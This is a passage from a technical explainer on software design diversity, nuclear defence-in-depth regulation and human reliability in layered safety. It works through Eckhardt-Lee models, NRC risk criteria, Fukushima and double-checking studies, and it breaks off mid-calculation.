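Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected to the experiment for several years. They argued that it was a casual classroom exercise with no imposed development standards and too little testing. A rigorous process, they said, would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. They also cited a UCLA study in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

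*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that the UCLA study counted identical faults, not coincident failures, and never tested independence. Testing after acceptance found five more faults in the UCLA programs, two of them identical. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that faults shared between programs are more likely than others to survive testing.

On the quality of their programs, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly. They conceded that this comparison might be unfair, because Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. They also argued that the six-language study left little room for diversity, because its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms.

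The best check on the dispute is a later NASA experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The developers followed a method close to UCLA's, and Kelly was part of the team. The team ran the twenty resulting programs on 921,000 inputs, and their failures were not independent either.

The critics may still be right that a stricter process reduces coincident failures. When Knight and Leveson wrote their reply, nobody had tested this in a controlled experiment. They claimed little for their own result, which came from one small problem and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that designers should not assume versions fail independently, but did not say that using several versions was useless.

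### How uneven difficulty produces joint failures

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explain mathematically why separately developed programs do not fail independently. They treat developing a version as picking one at random from all the programs that developers might write to a given specification.

Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the chance that a program picked in this way fails on x. In use, the inputs also arrive at random. The probability that one program fails is E[θ], the average difficulty weighted by how often each input arrives.

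Now pick two programs separately. On any particular input x, their failures are independent, and both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To get the joint failure probability for an unknown future input, take the average of this square:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the result of the multiplication rule. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So on average, two separately developed programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams have no contact with each other.

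Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.5, and that no program ever fails on the rest. One program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and multiplying gives 0.005² = 0.000025. The true figure is

0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025

which is a hundred times higher. When the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second fails half the time and not one time in two hundred.

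The amount of protection can vary widely even when the average failure rate is the same, as the next table shows. A single program has a PFD of 0.005 in every row.

| Share of inputs that are hard | θ on those inputs | Probability that both programs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.000025 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.00025 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.005 |

In the last row, the second program adds no protection. A low failure rate is therefore not evidence of independence, as Eckhardt and Lee point out, because the variance determines how far the joint failure probability departs from the product of the two programs' failure probabilities.

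Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of program versions needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The average program fails on two inputs in ten thousand. A majority-vote system would need five versions to get below one failure in a billion if the versions failed independently, but under the model it needs seventeen.

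Majority voting makes failure more likely on inputs that defeat more than half of all programs. If θ = 0.6, a single program fails 60% of the time and a majority of three fails 64.8% of the time, and adding more voters increases the failure rate further. A protection system that acts when any one of its channels detects danger avoids this problem but raises more false alarms.

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the model from software to hardware whose failure probability varies with its operating conditions. Two pumps may fail independently on any given day, but if both are more likely to fail on hot days, their failures over a year are correlated.

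### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population, as they might if two teams worked separately. A manager can instead make the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Engineers call this forced diversity, and Airbus used it for the flight control software of the A320.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to this case. Let θ_A(x) be the difficulty of input x for programs that developers write with method A, and θ_B(x) its difficulty with method B. For a given input, the two programs again fail independently, so both fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

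P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Two methods might each have θ = 0.5 on a hard 1% of inputs and θ = 0 on the rest. How often both fail then depends on how many inputs are hard for both.

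| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Probability that both programs fail |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 0.00025 |
| 1% | 0.000025 |
| None | 0 |

The overlap must be as low as 1%, the level chance alone would produce, for the pair to match the independent figure. The pair can beat that figure only if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easier for the other. With an overlap of 10%, the multiplication rule is still wrong by a factor of ten, but the pair fails a tenth as often as two programs from the same method. Forced diversity can therefore be well worth having even when it doesn't justify a claim of independence.

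Using two different methods does not always help. If programs from method B fail on 60% of the inputs that are hard for A, and on many others as well, an A and a B program fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.003. Two programs from method A would fail together less often, with probability 0.0025. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) also warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that a very different but much less reliable method can make the pair worse.

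The number of versions built with each method also matters. Littlewood and Miller show that if any one of five versions is enough to prevent harm, and three equally good methods (A, B and C) are available, the pattern AABBC is better than AAABC. They found no comparably simple rule for systems in which two out of three versions must be right, and in those systems using different methods can even do worse than using a single one.

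To claim that programs written by two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, a developer would need to know that the methods' difficulties have a negative covariance over the inputs that will occur in use. Estimating this directly means writing many programs with each method and running them all on the same inputs. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from existing experiments and found that it was positive in the Knight and Leveson data and negative in an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived, and establishing it took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, which is more than any ordinary project will have.

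A developer might instead argue from the methods' known strengths, for example that one is good at handling sudden pressure changes and the other at handling slow leaks. But engineers usually know which mistakes a method helps people avoid, not how often those mistakes would cause failures in operation. When two safety systems measure different things, such as pressure and temperature, there is good reason to expect fewer shared sensor failures, but the programs that interpret the readings may still tend to fail in the same situations.

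### Several versions or one better version

If diverse versions are not independent, a developer might do better to spend the whole budget on one good program. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, which would otherwise affect every version.

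*Are N average software versions better than 1 good version* (Hatton, 1997) used the Knight and Leveson data to compare the two strategies. The programs in that data had an average failure probability of 0.0007, and systems of three versions with a majority vote averaged 0.00004, about 17 times better. If failures had been independent, the three-version systems would have averaged about 0.0000015, almost 500 times better than a single version. The NASA experiment had a similar pattern, with average failure probabilities of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three.

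Hatton argues that diverse channels keep much of their benefit even when their failures are correlated, and that developers have no dependable way to improve a single program by as much. In *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, he concludes that diverse channels are significantly superior even to the current state of the art, especially where failures are costly, and that they are cost-effective in the long run.

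Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agree that the known experiments favour diversity, but only "on average". In the Knight and Leveson data, some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A manager can use an average to predict reliability before choosing a strategy, but an assessor cannot use it to determine how reliable a particular system is.

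Another objection is that dividing a team's effort among several versions makes each one worse. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha asked in 2001 whether a team with limited time and money should write one reliable program or three that vote. For this reason, he almost always favoured the single program, even if the three had uncorrelated faults.

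The disagreement is about how much more reliable a single program becomes when more effort is spent on it. If three versions cost three times as much as one and fail 17 times less often, the single program is the better choice only if tripling its budget makes it more than 17 times as reliable. That may be realistic for a program that has had little testing. It becomes less likely as the program improves, because the remaining faults are rarer and removing each one helps less. Littlewood and colleagues add that a second version need not always do everything the first does, so two versions may cost less than twice as much as one.

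Large language models can now write programs cheaply, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how people have begun to experiment with many versions of the same program. If one model writes every version from the same specification, the versions resemble repeated draws from one population, which is the situation Eckhardt and Lee analysed. However, a developer with fifty versions could count how many fail on each input and so estimate θ(x), which used to be impractical outside an experiment.

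### What to ask of a "diverse" design

An assessor should first find out what "diverse" refers to. It may mean that separate teams did the work, that the finished designs look different, or that the designs fail on different inputs. Only the last reduces the joint failure probability, and the first two are indirect evidence that the designs fail on different inputs. A list of different suppliers and programming languages is therefore not enough to justify multiplying two probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs).

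The most useful evidence comes from running the proposed measure on inputs that the remaining layers miss. If it fails on 2% of all inputs but on 40% of the ones that get past the other layers, the safety case should use 40%. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, version 7 failed on 0.007% of all inputs but on about 17% of the inputs that version 12 got wrong (71 of 427).

The assessor also needs to know where the test inputs came from. They should reflect how often each situation occurs in use, with enough rare and difficult cases to reveal failures the designs share. A test set of mostly easy inputs will make almost any two designs look independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

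Some developers test two versions by running them on the same inputs, investigating only when the results differ and assuming that matching results are correct. Suppose each version fails on 100 inputs in a million, and on 20 of those both give the same wrong answer. If the developers find and fix every disagreement, each version's PFD falls from 0.0001 to 0.00002, but the joint failure probability stays at 0.00002. Multiplying the two PFDs therefore underestimates the joint failure probability by a factor of 2,000 before the testing and 50,000 after it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the more general trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

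Dividing the demands into classes makes a claim more realistic, but the layers may still not fail independently within each class. In the earlier example of stuck valves and power losses, layers B and C would fail together on 2.095% of demands if they were independent within each cause. Some power losses are probably harder than others for both layers, which would raise the figure. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that regulators use a sum of this kind to limit what a developer may claim, so the safety case could claim a joint failure rate no lower than 2.095%.

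Without data on joint failures, an assessor can still check whether the claim depends on diversity. The assessor assumes that the old pair of layers fail independently and that the new pair's failures overlap as much as possible, so the new pair's joint failure probability equals the smaller of its two PFDs. If the supervisor has a PFD of 0.1 and the old switch 0.01, the old pair's joint failure probability is 0.001. A replacement switch passes this test if its PFD is 0.001 or lower. One with a PFD of 0.005 might also be good enough, but only if the developer can show that it fails on no more than 1% of the occasions when the supervisor fails, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Without that evidence, it could fail on as many as 5% of those occasions.

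## Trading prevention against containment and emergency response

The replacement switches in the earlier examples act at the same point in an accident as the switches they replace. Operators also propose trades between measures that act at different points, such as better equipment to prevent accidents in return for a smaller evacuation zone. These trades are harder to judge because the two measures serve different purposes and may leave different kinds of accident possible. Most of the thinking about them comes from nuclear power.

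### The five nuclear levels

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote the standard description of defence in depth for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its report, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), sorts a plant's protections into five successive levels.

| Level | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Safety margins, careful choice of materials, staff training |
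| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Automatic limits on reactor power, regular inspections |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Emergency cooling after a coolant pipe breaks |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Filtered venting of the containment, improvised water supplies |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Sheltering, evacuation, restrictions on food |

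The first four levels protect the physical barriers around the radioactive material. In a water-cooled reactor, these are the fuel, the metal cladding around it, the walls of the cooling system, and the containment, a strong, nearly leak-tight structure around the reactor. The group first described the five levels in 1988 (Yllera, *Assessment of Defence in Depth*, 2017), and they are still the basis of the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

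The advisory group gives prevention priority because a plant generally performs worse once it leaves its normal state. Engineers also know more about how a pump behaves in ordinary operation than in a hot, flooded room after a pipe has burst, so they can predict the effect of preventive measures more accurately.

However, strong prevention does not entitle an operator to drop the later levels. The IAEA group considers dismissing off-site emergency plans inconsistent with defence in depth, even when the operator expects the other levels to work. An operator also may not use accident management at level 4 to excuse design faults at earlier levels. Having several protections does not justify running a plant while one is missing, as the Buncefield depot did with Tank 911.

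Independent levels of protection are not possible for some events. For example, if the steel vessel that holds the reactor core suddenly broke apart, later protections might not be enough. The group's answer is to take several precautions against the event itself, including extra safety margins, careful choice of materials and periodic inspection.

### Equal expected deaths, different accidents

Suppose that an industrial plant has an accident 0.001 times a year, and that each accident kills 100 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year. The operator can afford to make accidents ten times rarer or to make each one ten times less deadly:

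0.0001 per year × 100 deaths = 0.01 deaths a year

0.001 per year × 10 deaths = 0.01 deaths a year

The two options look equivalent. The difference becomes clear if a hundred such plants each run for 40 years, or 4,000 plant-years in total.

| | Rarer accidents | Less deadly accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 40 | 40 |
| Expected accidents | 0.4 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one accident | 33% | 98% |
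| Chance of an accident that kills 100 | 33% | 0% |
| Chance that all accidents together kill at least 100 | 33% | 0.8% |

With rarer accidents, there is a two-in-three chance that nobody dies and a one-in-three chance of a catastrophe. With less deadly accidents, some people almost certainly die, but probably far fewer than 100.

No calculation can determine which of these is better. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths has no reason to prefer either. Someone who thinks one accident with 100 deaths is worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each would choose the less deadly accidents. One way to express this view is to square the number of deaths before multiplying by the frequency. The rarer accidents then score 0.0001 × 100² = 1 and the less deadly ones 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. To bring its score down to 0.1, prevention would have to make accidents a hundred times rarer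 rather than ten times.

Accidents also cause harm other than deaths. The option whose accidents are less deadly has ten times as many of them, and each may wreck the plant, injure workers and contaminate land. Evacuation saves people but does not prevent the contamination.

Measures that reduce average deaths equally can also differ in how often they leave many people dead. One evacuation plan might save 90 of the 100 people in every accident. Another might save all of them in nine accidents out of ten and nobody in the tenth, for instance because the only road is blocked. Both plans reduce the average from 100 deaths to 10, but with the second plan an accident that kills 100 people happens 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, as often as with better prevention. A safety case for such a trade therefore needs to include the range of possible death tolls as well as the average.

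The options also depend on different assumptions. Preventive measures usually work against particular causes. If the analyst has overlooked a cause that adds 0.0002 accidents a year, and the new preventive equipment does nothing about it, the expected number of deaths is

(0.0001 + 0.0002) × 100 = 0.03 a year

or three times the figure in the safety case. Measures that limit the consequences may still work, whatever caused the accident, and would keep the figure down to 0.0012 × 10 = 0.012.

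Those measures have a different weakness, because they have to work in the conditions that the accident creates. If one accident in five has a cause that also makes evacuation impossible, such as an earthquake, the average death toll rises from 10 to

(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 100) = 28

and the expected number of deaths to 0.028 a year. Accidents that kill 100 people would then happen 0.0002 times a year, twice as often as with better prevention.

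### Whether every level should be compulsory

In the United States, the dispute over these trades grew as analysts learned to calculate the risk of a whole nuclear plant using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). J. N. Sorensen and three members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), described two schools of thought in a paper attached to the committee's *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999).

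Structuralists require every main line of defence, whatever the calculated risk. They ask what would happen if each barrier failed, and provide something to deal with that failure. A plant must therefore have a containment and an emergency plan even if its designers calculate that nobody will ever need them.

Rationalists begin with numerical limits on risk and use a PRA to check whether the plant meets them. They then ask how wrong the result could be and add protection only to make up for that uncertainty.

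The two schools can disagree widely about containment. Analysts measure a plant's risk partly by the frequencies of core damage and of large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect the people nearby. In an example from the ACRS letter, the limits are 100 core damage accidents and 10 large early releases per million reactor-years.

Suppose a designer calculates 8 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. Even if every one caused a large early release, the plant would meet both limits without a containment. A structuralist would still require one, while the committee acknowledged that a rationalist might conceivably accept the plant without it. But if the designer has overlooked most of the causes and the true figure is 80, the rate of large early releases without a containment would be eight times the limit. A containment that prevents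 a large early release in nine accidents out of ten would reduce that rate to 8 per million reactor-years.

The best argument for the structuralist view is that a calculation cannot include unknown causes, but a containment may still protect people from an accident nobody foresaw. The IAEA group adds that several independent levels make a plant's safety easier to prove. Three independent levels that each fail on one demand in a hundred would all fail together on one demand in a million, and engineers can check a failure rate of one in a hundred against operating records. A single level would need a failure rate of one in a million, which nobody would have enough operating experience to confirm.

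The main weakness of the structuralist view is that it gives engineers no point at which to stop adding barriers, because they can always ask what happens if the newest one fails. The ACRS complained that people had made seemingly arbitrary appeals to defence in depth to avoid sensible changes, and that concerns about defence in depth had delayed rules on software-based control systems. Engineers using this approach had also missed some serious accident sequences because nobody looked at the plant as a whole. For example, high-pressure coolant can burst into pipework built for lower pressure and escape outside the containment. Analysts recognised the importance of this sequence only after they developed PRA.

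An advantage of the rationalist view is that it requires a reason for each protection. A PRA can show which layers reduce the risk and which only add cost, so money can go where it does the most good. The view's weakness is that it relies on analysts knowing how uncertain they are, and the largest errors may come from things they left out. The fire assessments of the time ignored smoke, so even a careful estimate of the uncertainty in their figures would not have included the damage smoke could do.

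The committee proposed a separate limit on uncertainty to make the rationalist method workable. For example, a regulator might require 95% confidence that large early releases stay below 10 per million reactor-years. A plant with a best estimate of 8 and an upper estimate of 80 would fail, so its designers would have to add a containment, reduce the core damage frequency or find better evidence. The committee conceded that setting the limit would take considerable judgement, especially for uncertainties that a PRA does not measure.

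Sorensen and colleagues suggested a compromise that kept the structuralist requirement for a balance between prevention and mitigation but let risk analysis decide the details. Smoke, which the analysis did not cover, would still need prescribed barriers. They expected the rationalist view to provide the stronger foundation once PRAs covered most of what mattered.

Newer US rules still combine the two. The NRC finalised Part 53, its framework for advanced reactors, in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense in depth* says that defence in depth is meant to compensate for uncertainties in the analysis, which is the rationalist definition. The same section forbids a safety analysis from relying exclusively on one design feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust", whereas a rationalist might accept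 a single feature if the evidence for it were good enough. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises this limit as a remnant of older assumptions and argues that a fully risk-informed rule would base the amount of defence in depth on uncertainty and risk.

The NRC is considering a more direct trade. On 1 July 2026 it proposed letting every kind of reactor use more flexible emergency planning, with planning zones scaled to the plant's radiological risk (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Operators would still have to give reasonable assurance that they can protect people in an emergency, and would need to be able to extend the response beyond the zone.

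Reducing emergency planning is easiest to justify for a reactor that contains less radioactive material, because even its worst accident would do less harm. It is harder to justify for a large reactor whose calculated risk is low only because its designers expect accidents to be rare, since the emergency plan matters most if they are wrong.

### How Regulatory Guide 1.174 judges a change

Operators of existing US plants can use NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018) to justify changes to a plant's approved design or procedures on risk grounds. The 2018 version, Revision 3, is the latest listed in NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* as of its February 2026 update. NRC accepts the guide's method, but operators may justify changes in other ways.

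The change must comply with current regulations unless the operator asks for an exemption. It must also be consistent with defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins and cause at most a small increase in risk. The operator must monitor its effects afterwards. Because the guide allows a small increase in risk, it is more lenient than a strict test of equivalence, which would allow none. The table gives the NRC's approximate limits, per million reactor-years.

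| Increase in core damage | Increase in large early releases | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 0.1 | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total risk |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if total core damage is below 100 and total large early releases below 10 |
| Above 10 | Above 1 | Does not normally consider it |

The request has to meet both sets of limits. Operators also have to track the cumulative effect of their changes, since many small increases could add up to a large one.

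Besides meeting the limits, the operator has to preserve a "reasonable balance" among the four layers into which the NRC divides defence in depth: a robust design that prevents accidents from starting, prevention of core damage if one does start, containment of radioactive material, and protection of the public. The layers need not be equally strong, but the change must not make any of them significantly less effective, and the operator cannot rely on the PRA alone to show this. These requirements rest on the structuralist argument that some ways of failing are still unknown and so are missing from every calculation.

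The NRC also warns against "overreliance on programmatic activities", such as inspections, training and manual procedures, to compensate for weaker equipment. Reliance may be excessive if a programme replaces an engineered means of performing a safety function, or if a mistake in the programme could disable the equipment. The NRC accepts temporary measures more readily, as long as the operator needs them rarely or for a suitably short time. OSHA's rule on locks and tags similarly favours devices that physically prevent harm.

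An operator who combines several changes in one request should also not offset increases in risk from more likely events with improvements against unlikely ones, such as earthquakes, even if both concern the same safety function.

According to the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry trade association, objected that the draft of Revision 3 might be too prescriptive because the agency's commissioners had decided in 2016 against formal criteria for adequate defence in depth. The final guide does not quantify a "reasonable" balance or a "significant" reduction, so it still leaves much to judgement, as the payment card rules do.

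### A generator in exchange for an automatic spray

Suppose a plant has a water spray that cools the containment after an accident. The spray starts automatically, has its own diesel pump and fails in 5% of core damage accidents. For simplicity, assume that every failure leads to a large early release. The operator offers to install another emergency generator, which would prevent many accidents after a severe earthquake. In return, it wants to remove the spray's automatic controls, which are expensive to maintain, and have staff start the spray by hand. The manual spray would fail in 10% of core damage accidents.

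Pipe breaks are more common than severe earthquakes at this plant, but they cause core damage less often because the plant copes with them better. All figures are per million reactor-years.

| Cause | Core damage now | Core damage after the trade | Large early releases now | Large early releases after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe break | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Severe earthquake | 30 | 10 | 1.5 | 1 |
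| Total | 40 | 20 | 2 | 2 |

The trade halves the core damage frequency and leaves the large early release frequency unchanged, so it passes the numerical test. An analyst who looked only at the totals would call it an improvement.

The change would probably fail the rest of the review. It makes containment less effective because the spray fails twice as often when needed, and the NRC mentions sprays among the equipment that a change should not significantly impair. It also permanently replaces an automatic system with a manual procedure. Releases after pipe breaks double, while the compensating improvement applies only to earthquakes, which are less likely than pipe breaks.

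These objections matter partly because the 10% figure is uncertain. After a severe earthquake, staff may be injured or unable to reach the pump. If the manual spray failed in 30% of those accidents, earthquakes would cause 10 × 0.3 = 3 large early releases per million reactor-years, and the total would rise from 2 to 4. The NRC would not normally consider a request that increased the total by 2.

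The operator could still install the generator and keep the automatic spray, which would reduce large early releases to 20 × 0.05 = 1 per million reactor-years. A more modest request, such as testing the spray less often at the existing plant, might also succeed. If less testing raised the spray's failure probability from 5% to 5.2%, large early releases would increase by 40 × 0.002 = 0.08 per million reactor-years, which is within the lowest band, and the spray would still be almost as effective as before.

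### One flood, several levels

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The reactors that were running shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as intended. Less than an hour later a tsunami, much higher than the plant's defences were designed for, flooded the site. Fuel melted in three reactors, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

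Counted by level, the plant had many protections, but the flood damaged several of them at once.

| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The site's flood protection was too low |
| 2 | Operators lost many of the instruments they needed to monitor the reactors |
| 3 | Water disabled cooling pumps, most of the generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power |
| 4 | Staff had to improvise cooling and vent the containments without normal power, in darkness and high radiation |
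| 5 | The earthquake and tsunami had damaged roads and communications, which hampered the emergency response |

The IAEA group had warned in 1996 that a fire, flood or earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. The Fukushima Daiichi accident raised questions about how effective defence in depth is, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2016 report *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants*.

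Assuming that levels of protection fail independently can greatly understate the risk. Suppose that a flood reaches a plant 0.001 times a year and that three levels of protection each fail on one demand in a hundred. If they fail independently, the flood causes a disaster 0.001 × 0.01³ = 0.000000001 times a year. If the water always disables all three, it does so 0.001 times a year, a million times as often. The beta factor might not reveal this, because engineers usually apply it to similar channels within one system, while a flood can disable pumps, batteries and roads, which otherwise have little in common.

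Rules after the accident put more emphasis on separating the levels. In 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for the loss of their normal and emergency power, including with portable equipment protected from floods and earthquakes. Since the IAEA revised its design requirements in 2016, designers must make the levels independent as far as practicable and, in particular, separate the features that deal with melted fuel from the safety systems meant to prevent melting. The definition in Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations also calls for two or more "independent and redundant" layers.

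None of these rules requires complete independence. The NRC accepts that independence might not be achievable for every barrier in every scenario, because some accidents challenge several barriers at once. An operator who proposes a trade between levels therefore has to determine which levels each external hazard would disable together.

In the spray example, the operator would have to consider where the new generator will stand. Suppose that all the generators are in a basement, and that floods disable them and cause core damage 10 times per million reactor-years. If the spray's diesel pump stands above the water and starts automatically, floods cause 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 large early releases per million reactor-years. If staff have to start the pump by hand and cannot reach it through the water, floods cause 10. With floods included, the trade would raise the plant's total from 2.5 to 12, even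 though the original table showed no increase.

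## Counting people as a safety layer

The manual spray in the last example works only if staff know they have to start the pump and can reach it in time. Many stacks of safety layers depend on people in this way. Operators answer alarms, nurses check each other's work, and pilots take over from faulty equipment. In every fuel storage study that Chambers and colleagues assessed after the Buncefield explosion, human factors appeared to dominate some of the figures.

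### When a response to an alarm earns credit

Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, explain what a plant must establish before it credits an operator's response. The operator first needs a clear signal. exida's *Using Alarms as a Layer of Protection* names two common problems: nuisance alarms, which sound when no action is needed, and alarm floods, in which many alarms sound at once.

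The operator also needs enough time to notice the deviation, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it. At one terminal in the fuel storage studies, an operator who hears the high-level alarm has to contact the ship and the staff on site, who then stop the ship's pumps and close the valves. Suppose the tank overflows 20 minutes after the alarm. If the operator takes 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 4 to diagnose the problem and 2 to decide, and the others need 14 minutes to stop the flow, the response takes 22 minutes and earns no credit, however conscientious the operator is. Somebody has to time the action on site, because some large manual valves take several people more than an hour to close.

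The operator must know the right action in advance. Bridges and Clark recommend a written troubleshooting guide, because nobody can predict the state of the rest of the plant when the alarm sounds. They also recommend initial training and, if the plant relies on its own drills as evidence, a drill about once a year for everyone who may have to respond. Bridges and Clark assume that the action will fail every time if it is missing from the written instructions or staff do not practise it often enough.

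Finally, the response has to be independent of the mistake that made it necessary. Bridges and Clark apply this condition to whole workgroups. If one member makes the initial mistake, neither the rest of the group nor the supervisor earns credit for catching it, because colleagues quickly come to trust each other. Operations and maintenance staff usually count as one group for the same reason. A separate group can earn credit if it shares no staff with the first, has an incentive to find mistakes, and has audits and near-miss reports showing that it acts on them.

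Bridges and Clark normally allow an exception if the second action happens in a different place or long enough after the first, or if a reminder alarm repeats often enough to leave time for a response. Without an exception, the supervisor in the earlier tank example can be credited against the planner's mistake only if the two work in separate groups.

### Why the credit is usually about tenfold

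Bridges and Clark expect an operator to fail on about 5% of demands when all of these conditions are at their best. Analysts normally round this up to a PFD of 0.1, a tenfold reduction in risk. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a conference presentation, some companies give alarms no credit, while others credit them with up to a hundredfold reduction. A hundredfold reduction would require operators to fail only a fifth as often as Bridges and Clark expect under ideal conditions.

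A person's reliability can also change much faster than a device's. Bridges and Clark estimate that fatigue can multiply error rates by up to 20, which would raise a PFD of 0.05 to 1. Poor communication or badly designed displays can multiply error rates by ten. Measurements of operators' responses on quiet weekday mornings may therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond during a restart after two weeks of overtime.

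These figures make it hard for a person to stand in for the high-level switch during a repair, because the substitute may fail on no more than one demand in a hundred. An operator who answers an alarm among other duties would not meet this limit. Someone whose only task is to measure the level throughout the delivery might, since Bridges and Clark expect about one error in a hundred for a well-designed routine task. But that would only just match the switch, and the site would need evidence that its own staff perform that well.

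### Double-checking medicines

There is more data on human checks in hospitals, where nurses give thousands of doses and often must have a colleague check them first. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched for quantitative studies and found thirteen. Ten were observational and three were randomised trials, two on hospital wards and one with a simulated patient.

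The reviewers rated only three of the thirteen studies as good. One of these found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, and another found no significant difference. The third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients. The table shows the most informative comparisons. An odds ratio below 1 means errors were less likely with a double-check.

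| Setting | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial, three geriatric wards, 129,234 doses | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking, 2.98 with single checking | Some errors came to light only through voluntary reports |
| Randomised trial, 5,238 insulin injections | Odds ratio 0.85 (0.59 to 1.21) after adjusting for differences between nurses | Nurses reported their own errors in one group, while researchers reviewed records in the other |
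| Simulated patient, 43 pairs of nurses | Wrong dose caught by 33% with double-checking and 9% without; wrong drug by 100% and 54% | The two groups gave different drugs |
| Observation of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital | Odds ratio 0.44 (0.27 to 0.72) | Nobody assigned the double-checks at random |

Even the favourable results fall well short of a tenfold reduction. If double-checking caused the whole difference on the geriatric wards, the second nurse let through 2.12/2.98, or 71%, of the errors that would otherwise have reached patients, which is a PFD of 0.71. In the simulation, 67% of the double-checking group missed the dose error, compared with 91% of the others, which gives a similar figure. The wrong drug was easier to spot, which suggests that the credit for a second person depends heavily on the kind of mistake.

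For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers on nine wards of a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

Double-checking had no significant association with errors among the 3,563 doses for which hospital policy required it. The odds ratio was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21, so the results are consistent with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

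Nurses also chose to double-check about a quarter of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require a double-check. Errors were less likely on the doses they double-checked, with an odds ratio of 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95). People may concentrate better on a check they think is necessary. But the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful in general, and an observational study cannot easily separate the two explanations.

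### Independent and primed checks

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription before hearing the first nurse's answer, and the two then compare results. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by announcing the dose and asking for confirmation. Westbrook and colleagues studied 3,563 cases where a double-check was mandatory. The check was independent in only 36 cases and primed in 3,296, and in the other 231 it was incomplete or not done.

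An illustrative calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the first nurse gets 5% of doses wrong and that a second nurse who works independently misses one wrong dose in ten. Wrong doses then reach patients

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

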